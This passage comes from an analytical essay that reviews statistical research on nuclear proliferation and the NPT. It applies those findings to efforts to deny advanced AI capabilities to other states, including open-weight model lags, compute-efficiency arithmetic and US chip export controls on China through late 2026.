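Most of the studies treat each country in each year as a separate case, so Sweden in 1960 is one case and Sweden in 1961 is another. For each case, researchers record facts such as the country's wealth, its rivals and allies, and how far it had got towards a bomb. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides that progress into three successive stages, in which a government explores the idea of a weapon, pursues one in earnest, and acquires it.

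A regression estimates how each recorded fact changes the chance of moving to the next stage. A common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme that year, each x is a recorded fact about the country, and each b measures how strongly that fact is associated with starting a programme when the other facts stay the same. If the b for having a military rival is 0.7, a rival roughly doubles the odds, because e^0.7 is about 2. That may still be a small change, such as from a 1 per cent chance to about 2 per cent. Singh and Way also used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step this year if it has not already done so.

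### Thousands of cases but only ten bombs

A study of 150 countries over 50 years has 7,500 cases, one for each country in each year, and in nearly all of them no weapons programme began. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. If researchers compared two equally large groups of cases and found seven new weapons programmes in one and three in the other, the first group would look more than twice as prone to proliferation. If historians then found that two of the seven programmes belonged in the other group, the difference would disappear.

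Mistakes of this size are likely, because governments hide their weapons programmes and scholars disagree about when those programmes began and ended. Researchers also have to decide whether India acquired a weapon in 1974, when it tested what it called a peaceful device, or some years later. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which warns that small changes in coding can reverse a study's findings.

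Splitting each country's history into years adds less information than it seems to. A Swedish government that had decided against the bomb did not decide afresh each year, and it was also watching West Germany. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, argue that such yearly cases are not truly independent across time or between countries.

### Capacity, threats and protectors

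Singh and Way studied about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000. They found that proliferation was associated with economic development, a threatening neighbourhood, the lack of a great-power protector, and weak ties to the world economy. The risk of proliferation rose as poor countries grew richer and could afford a programme, then fell among the richest.

Jo and Gartzke (2007) used a similar design on an earlier span of years and analysed starting a weapons programme separately from possessing weapons. Technological capacity and security threats helped predict which countries started programmes. Economic capacity, security threats and domestic politics helped predict which countries possessed weapons.

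It is harder to tell which of these causes mattered most. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, noted that Singh and Way identify the statistically significant variables but leave their relative importance unclear. PNNL therefore fed the same data into a Bayesian network, a model that shows how much each fact should change an analyst's estimate. In related work, PNNL tested its models by using them to predict past events and found that adding social factors to technical ones improved the predictions. This partly supports the view that most states able to build the bomb chose not to.

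Bleek and Lorber (2014) found that countries with a security guarantee were less likely to proliferate. A fair comparison is difficult because protectors choose whom to protect. They often choose countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, and this would make guarantees look less effective than they are. But a protector may also insist on nuclear restraint before it offers a guarantee, in which case part of the apparent effect comes from that pressure rather than from the guarantee itself.

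### Who signs a treaty

This problem is even more serious in studies of the NPT. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) counted 13 earlier quantitative studies, of which six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed or insignificant results. Even a strong correlation would prove little about the treaty's effect, because governments that never wanted the bomb could sign without giving anything up.

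A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are interested in nuclear weapons and each has a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year. The other 80 never start one. Suppose also that 76 of the uninterested countries and 8 of the interested ones join a treaty that has no effect on anyone.

| | Countries | Interested in weapons | Expected new programmes in a year | Annual rate |
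|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 84 | 8 | 0.8 | about 1% |
| **Non-members** | 16 | 12 | 1.2 | 7.5% |

Non-members appear almost eight times as likely as members to start a programme, even though the treaty has had no effect. A researcher who knew which countries were interested in nuclear weapons could compare interested members with interested non-members, and would find a rate of 10 per cent in both groups.

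No researcher knows for certain which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted nuclear weapons because, as CSIS points out, a government that wants them will try to look like one that does not. Some members never had any interest. Others wanted weapons but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In still others, a later government regretted joining but feared that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrained only the governments that still wanted weapons, and the membership list does not identify them.

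Fuhrmann and Lupu try to address this by matching. They first estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, based on what is known about it. They then pair members with non-members that are very similar on that estimate and on the other variables, and compare what they did. They estimate the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, a reduction of about five-sixths.

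CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, and the treaty probably did restrain some members. However, matching can correct only for things that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's secret wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their result. A secret wish for the bomb might be that strong, since it affects both whether a government signs and what that government does afterwards.

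CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. This counts in the treaty's favour, but the countries most determined to build weapons could stay out or, like North Korea, leave.

Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect. If Argentina holds back because Brazil has joined, the treaty has restrained a non-member, and the gap between the two groups shrinks. The comparison can overstate the effect too. Jo and Gartzke found that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the whole system. For an AI regime, the system-wide effect would matter more, because a few determined outsiders could do much of the damage the regime was meant to prevent.

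### How well the explanations predict

A model can fit past cases closely because its builder chose variables that happened to match them. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as important. Extreme bounds analysis checks whether each variable's effect survives across many combinations of the others. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees and can detect variables that matter only in combination.

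Fewer than half of the 31 variables strongly explained the existing pattern, and even fewer improved predictions. According to Solingen and Malnight, Bell found that the usual models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. New weapons programmes are so rare that a forecaster who always predicted "no" would nearly always be right, but would miss every new programme.

These failures do not show that threats, alliances or sanctions are unimportant, and Bell does not claim that they do. Researchers may be measuring the wrong thing. Solingen and Malnight give the example of trade openness, which researchers usually measure by how much a country trades. South Korea's Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking economic strategy in 1964, when his country still traded very little, so this measure would have missed the change. Threats are also hard to measure because they affect a decision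 only as leaders perceive them.

Solingen and Malnight prefer to compare cases closely. They argue that since the 1970s, governments have given up the bomb mainly when they chose to open their economies to the world. This is Solingen's own theory, and there have been fewer than a dozen reversals, too few to test it much better than the other theories. But it fits Singh and Way's finding about weak ties to the world economy.

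Most studies assume that the causes of proliferation have stayed the same since 1945, although the technology has become easier to obtain and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist at first. More recent work questions this assumption. Kaplow (2024) builds models from a moving window of years and tests each one on other periods. This is a better test for anyone who wants to apply the results to AI, since a pattern that did not last from the 1950s to the 1990s is a poor guide to a different technology.

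### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

The United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries through Atoms for Peace, a programme begun in the 1950s. Robichaud describes it in Asterisk as an extension of American soft power, and the NPT later made civilian nuclear help part of its bargain. Such help could encourage restraint by giving a country something to lose, but it could also train the people who would build a bomb.

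Fuhrmann (2009) found evidence of the second effect in more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

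Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA, which runs a technical cooperation programme alongside its inspections. They found that countries taking part in projects on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, and some of those skills also help in making material for a bomb.

Selection may again explain part of this pattern. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors and training. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, treats civilian help as a tool of suppliers' foreign policy. If suppliers mostly helped friendly states that had dangerous neighbours, those states would have been more likely to seek the bomb even without the help.

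The political scientist Nicholas Miller disputes the conclusion more directly. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he argues that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more able to build a bomb but also creates political pressures against building one. Outsiders watch the country more closely and are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

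Miller and Fuhrmann agree that civilian help spreads capacity but differ over how often governments used it for weapons. The kind of help probably explains some of the difference. A country that has learned to enrich uranium needs its supplier much less than one that imports a reactor and its fuel. Kroenig (2009) studied the most sensitive transfers, such as help with enrichment, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries without such help.

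For AI, this strengthens the case for offering access to a model on a supplier's servers instead of chips, weights or training for engineers.

### Penalties and dependence

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller. Miller attributes the decline to an American policy, begun in 1976, of making economic and military support conditional on giving up the bomb.

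This seems to conflict with the poor record of sanctions against countries such as Pakistan and North Korea. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, explains the conflict as another selection effect. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb and eight depend heavily on the United States. When Washington makes a believable threat, those eight drop the idea before anyone imposes sanctions. The other two have little to lose and carry on under sanctions. The record then shows sanctions failing both times they were used, although the threat of them deterred eight of the ten governments.

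Miller tested this using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that sanctions since the late 1970s had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred countries from starting them. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller attributes most of the decline in proliferation to this deterrence. He also finds that a threat can stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

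The argument explains persuasively why the visible record of sanctions looks so bad, but it is less certain that sanctions were the main reason states held back. Countries that depended on American trade often had American protection as well, so it is hard to tell whether they feared sanctions or had less need for a bomb. Export rules also tightened in the late 1970s, and many more states joined the NPT. Too few programmes started after 1980 for any regression to separate these causes cleanly.

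Promises may work better than coercion once a state has begun a nuclear programme. *The Right Tool* (2021) examines policies towards proliferating states from 1945 to 2012 and argues that lasting peacetime commitments are the most effective way to get them to reverse course. Coercion sometimes succeeded, but it often made further proliferation more likely. This is compatible with Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions works best before a country has started a programme.

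If the same held for AI, American penalties would work best on countries that rely on the United States for chips, trade and defence. Many of those are allies, whose AI worries Washington least. The threat of penalties would do much less to deter China, which depends less on American supplies. A joint American and Chinese regime would work on more countries, since few could manage if they lost suppliers in both. It would also have to stop each power from rescuing a country that the other had punished.

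Dependence can also weaken over time, because a country that expects to lose its supplier will look for another. Miller (2019) proposed steps to keep sanctions a viable tool against proliferation.

### Where civilian value breaks the comparison

Most governments in these studies did not want nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann and Lupu's study, states outside the NPT had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing them in a given year, and membership cut the odds by about 84 per cent. Suppose an AI treaty had the same proportional effect, but 80 per cent of governments would pursue advanced AI without it. The odds would fall from 4 to about 0.65, so 39 per cent of governments would still pursue advanced AI. A treaty could be as effective as the NPT by this measure and still fail to stop the technology from spreading.

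Capacity would also be a poorer warning sign for AI than for nuclear weapons. Building an enrichment plant is unusual, and inspectors and statisticians can record it. Allison and Herzog point out that commercial demand spreads general-purpose AI, so states are likely to have skilled people already. Most countries would therefore have data centres and engineers, including countries with no plans to break a ban.

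Miller's argument about energy programmes depends on civilian activity attracting scrutiny. Ordinary AI use is too common to attract it, but a very large cluster of chips might.

The finding about trade may even reverse for AI. Governments that wanted foreign investment and export markets had a reason to give up nuclear weapons, because the weapons added nothing to their economies and exposed them to sanctions. A government with the same goals today would probably want the best AI it could get, since its companies would have to compete with foreign firms that already use it.

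## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

A ban that many governments want to break may still be worth having if it delays them long enough. A ten-year delay would give the leading states time to learn how to make advanced AI safe or to negotiate a fairer arrangement, while a delay of ten weeks would hardly justify the diplomatic trouble. The length of the delay depends partly on whether suppliers control anything that an excluded state cannot do without.

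### Whether AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. The countries that supply those materials could form what Horowitz and Kahn call an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. The closest thing in AI is compute, which Horowitz and Kahn consider a poor substitute. Smugglers already move chips across borders, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Anyone can copy those methods, or a trained model, as often as they like.

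Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is much more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons. AI's value also rises incrementally, whereas even the crudest atomic bomb transforms a country's position. The one exception they allow is superintelligence, which might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

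The argument about inputs gives too little weight to how few companies make advanced chips, which Horowitz and Kahn themselves describe. Nvidia dominates chip design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it relies on the Dutch company ASML for its lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The number of governments involved is also small. According to CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the United States had enlisted the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to restrict supplies to China.

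Fissile material is also harder to monopolize than the comparison suggests. South Africa and Pakistan both enriched their own uranium, and Pakistan did so with a poor economy. Bomb material stayed scarce mostly because the industrial process is difficult. Making advanced chips is difficult in much the same way, but so far no company has matched ASML's best lithography machines.

Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger case about how long this will last. They expect Chinese companies to copy the technology eventually, and note that slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading quickly. They think export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the real policy question is how to use that time. Suppliers can therefore withhold chips, but probably not forever, so it would be useful to know how long they can do it.

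### How far behind open-weight models are

The quickest way for an excluded state to get a capable model is to download one. Klyman and Piliero point out that companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. Some of those companies let anyone download their models' weights. Several groups have measured how long it takes for a downloadable model to match the best closed ones.

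Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it used the index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

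Epoch's standard for catching up is generous. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch's earlier figure for the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is no sign here that open-weight models are steadily catching up.

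The real gap is probably wider. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, and the index leaves out models that nobody outside the company can test.

Hacking is one of the AI capabilities that worry governments most. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the gap in hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four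 months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack without help. Attacking one of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and none of the simulated networks has active defenders.

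AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, since a model might be four months behind at hacking but a year behind at biology. The results also don't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

So far the later evidence suggests that they have not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still rated it well below the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) they placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3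 was the best open-weight model in October on a version of the index for hacking, and it trailed by six to seven months.

A lag in months can also hide how far ahead the leaders are, because a follower can match what they had three months ago and still be a long way behind if they have just made a large advance. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the GitHub user yaroslavvb notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months before, but the best closed model by then scored 60. A recent advance by the leaders may also explain why two reports on Kimi K3.1 Pro from around the start of December 2026 seem to differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put it only 93 days behind the closed frontier, and an open-weight model from Amazon 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's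 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

For most governments, the open-weight lag matters most, because it applies even to a state with no AI developers of its own. But it reflects suppliers' decisions about releasing weights as much as the difficulty of the technology. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer could also delay release for two years, or never publish the weights. If China joined a denial regime and stopped its companies from releasing weights, most excluded states would lose their best source of models, and a lag of a few months would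 be a poor guide to how far behind they would fall.

### American, Chinese and other countries' models

If the target is China, the relevant gap is between the best American model and the best Chinese one. Epoch AI measured this gap on its index. For each day since 2023, it found when the leading American model last scored within a point of that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

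These data end in late 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Epoch's later scores show Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly passing o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so this gap and the open-weight lag largely measure the same thing.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7 per cent in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. However, a percentage lead on a test does not measure a lead in time. If every good model scores near the top, a lead of 2.7 per cent could represent many months of work.

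More recent reports suggest the gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because tighter rules were making it harder to rent foreign chips and American companies were getting better at stopping others from copying their models through distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative position, which may account for part of the 18-point gap on its index.

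It is less clear where other countries stand, because most of these comparisons are between American and Chinese developers. France has produced some of the stronger models from elsewhere. In April 2024 the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x22B, which scores about 121 on Epoch's index. The first version of GPT-4, then thirteen months old, scores about 126, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that Mistral used roughly a ninth as much computation. This result is too old to show where France stands now.

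### What a state could do with a tenth of the compute

A state that can't download a good model would have to train one with whatever chips it has, using better methods to make up for those it lacks. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a state with a tenth of the compute used for an existing model would need about two years to match it. For a gain of g a year and 1/k of the compute, the time is

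t = ln k / ln g

years. Estimates of g differ enormously. Some put it at about 6, and the highest run from 16 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | With 1/10 of the compute | With 1/100 | With 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3x** | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| **6x** | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **16x** | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| **60x** | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

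Each further tenfold cut in a state's compute adds the same delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, cutting a state's compute to a tenth delays it by ten months, and cutting it to a hundredth, which would be far harder to enforce, adds only ten more.

The estimates disagree partly because they depend on which models are compared. By Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with a sixth of the computation used for GPT-4, which was 21 months older. That is a gain in efficiency of about 2.8x a year, or somewhat more, since DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher. But another DeepSeek model, from May 2025, matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only three months with about an eighth of the computation. If that were a steady trend, the gain would be almost 4,000x a year, which is absurd. The second comparison probably reflects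 differences between two companies working at the same time, and perhaps some learning from other developers' models.

A follower benefits from published research, may be able to train on the outputs of stronger models, and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. The higher estimates are therefore probably closer to the truth for a state that is denied chips but can still read research papers and use foreign models. The lower ones may suit a state cut off from most of these.

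The calculation also assumes that computation is the only obstacle. A state with a tenth of the chips and no experienced engineers would take longer than the table suggests, and a state whose own stock of chips was growing would take less time. The shortage of chips would matter less if developers found that larger training runs no longer produced much better models. Horowitz and Kahn note that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears something like this.

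### A moving frontier and many copies

A state that matches an existing model may still be behind, because the leaders keep improving. The best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the leaders would gain another 29 points in the 2.1 years that a state might need to match one of today's best models. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. A state that needed only seven months would still be 8 points behind, about the same as the gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

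Chips also limit how much a state can do with a model once it has one. Suppose a leading state and an excluded state run the same model, the first on 100,000 chips and the second on 10,000. The leader can run ten times as many copies, so it can write ten times as much software or analyse ten times as many satellite images in a day. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the extra copies would also help the leader improve its next model sooner. The shortage of chips would hold back the excluded state's economy and army for years after it obtained the weights.

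Cost would hardly limit a hacker or a terrorist group. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones, one of its simulated networks, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that had not yet been updated, at about $1,000 each. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

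Restricting chips therefore works better against harms that require many copies of a model, such as a large military advantage, than against harms that require only a few. The usual public argument for denial is about criminals and terrorists, but protecting model weights matters much more for stopping them than restricting chips does.

### Weighing uranium and counting chips

Inspectors can account for bomb material by weighing it. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 30, it should have 120 left. If an inspector finds 112, 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Measurement errors make this harder in practice, especially in large plants. The amount needed for a bomb changes very little from year to year, so an old record of missing material remains useful.

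Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but the same number of chips could do more each year. At a gain of 3x a year, 1,000 chips could do as much in a year's time as 3,000 can today, and at 60x they could do as much as 60,000. A stock that was harmless when a treaty was signed could become enough for a banned model even if the state imported no more chips.

Developers may not need to keep their chips in one place. CyberScoop reported that the company Together trained a model, GPT-JT, in 2022 on a mixture of chips in different places, linked by slow internet connections. The model was small by today's standards, and training an advanced one this way would be much harder. If the method improves, inspectors who look for large data centres will miss more of the projects they are meant to find.

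Klyman and Piliero observe that it is fairly easy to notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving between countries. Model weights are harder for an inspector to track, because nothing goes missing from the owner's stock when someone sends a copy abroad.

### Denying a level or keeping a lead

A government that wants to deny AI capabilities to other states might be trying to keep them below a fixed level, such as the ability to help design a dangerous virus, or it might be trying to stay ahead of them, whatever level everyone reaches. It can keep its lead even as other states eventually reach every fixed level.

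Suppose an excluded state has a tenth of the leaders' compute, methods improve by 3x a year for everyone, and the leaders triple the compute in their largest training runs each year. The state can now match a model about one year old. If its own compute also triples each year, it will stay about a year behind. If a ban freezes its stock of chips, the lag grows by half a year every year and reaches about two and a half years after three years. Even with frozen chips, the state's models keep improving as long as the methods do, and they match today's best model after 2.1 years.

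The measurements support the aim of preserving a lead better than the aim of preventing other states from reaching a given capability. American developers have stayed ahead on Epoch's index since 2023, usually by four months to a year, and open-weight models have remained several months behind closed ones. Over the same period, Chinese developers have repeatedly reached capability levels that American developers reached first, and anyone can now download models better than GPT-4. American companies also have more money and more chips of their own, so these lags do not show that denial produced the lead.

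It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer from anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down safely. Without a number, a policy of preserving the lead has no defined endpoint, and an excluded state could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would never be lifted.

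A lead of four to seven months has some practical uses. AISI describes the lag in hacking as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer networks before similar models become available without safeguards. This is a good reason to delay the release of a particular model, but a much weaker reason for a treaty that would take years to negotiate, because the excluded states would probably have the models it was meant to deny them by the time it came into force.

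The value of that lead also depends on what the follower wants to do. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Many civilian users may be content with such models, but a government whose military rival has the newest systems could see even a lead of a few months as a reason to keep trying to break the ban.

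## What happened when the United States restricted AI by country

The United States has already tried on its own to deny AI capabilities to other states. It has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it announced quotas on the chips that most other countries could buy, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two American models for nineteen days. The excluded states had not agreed to any of these measures, and the United States offered most of them little or nothing in return.

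These cases probably understate what denial could achieve with broad support, because more governments would enforce a treaty and it could include some compensation. They are better evidence of how a supplier behaves when it can change the rules by itself.

### Chips for China

The October 2022 controls required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Connection speed matters because thousands of chips have to share results constantly during a training run. Nvidia responded by making the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence. A year later the United States dropped the limit on connection speed, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip, the H20. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April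 2025, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant them.

US rules also apply to chips made abroad, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. They cover an advanced chip made anywhere if the chip, or the plant that made it, is the direct product of listed American technology. They also apply when companies from restricted countries buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the Dubai subsidiary of a Beijing company would face the same presumption of denial as its parent.

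Chinese companies used the time between one rule and the next to stock up on American chips. Tencent told investors in November 2023 that it had enough Nvidia chips to develop its main model for at least a couple more generations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s. Because Chinese developers still had a lot of American chips, the early years of the controls are poor evidence of how they would fare without them.

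### The H200 sales

In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. The following month, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

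Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. He also pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The US government eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

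Then the Chinese government held up the chips. In July 2026, the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences. Each company had an American allowance of up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several big internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Running at half speed, those 600,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in about half an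 hour.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips, but gave no reason. It had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's family in the previous quarter.

China's government turned away much of the chip supply that the United States allowed, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, because it wanted to depend less on American suppliers. This contradicts the usual assumption in models of nonproliferation that an excluded state would take the technology if it could. China's choice looks reasonable in hindsight, since the supply ended ten months after the American rule that allowed it and only three months after the first reported deliveries. It also means the United States was not solely responsible for China's chip shortage in 2026.

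### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China, because successful smuggling leaves no public record. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is far more than the few tens of thousands of H200s that seem to have entered legally in 2026, but the lowest estimate would be too few to matter much.

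Renting chips abroad is simpler, and for most of this period it was largely legal. The Chinese government insisted on keeping most H200s outside the mainland, which suggests it was comfortable with this arrangement.

On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, and to look more closely at exports to several countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

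The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Direct licensed sales to China had been running at almost $10 billion a year. If the forecast is about right, the market for chips in data centres abroad that served Chinese customers was four to six times as large. The comparison is rough because many of those data centres have other customers too, but it suggests that the controls left the larger route to chips open for four years.

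Nvidia executive Colette Kress said the rules would not affect total revenue because other buyers were already waiting. This supports the earlier point that suppliers can refuse a customer during a shortage without losing revenue, but they may lobby much harder against such rules once the shortage ends.

### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He had some reason to exaggerate, since the complaint made his results look more impressive. But Chinese companies also rented chips abroad and queued for H200s, which they would not have done if they had enough chips at home.

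It is much harder to say how many months the controls cost them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but nobody knows what the gap would have been without the controls. Even if a shortage of compute were its only cause, the gap would not reveal how severe the shortage was. Rearranging the earlier formula for delay gives

k = g^t

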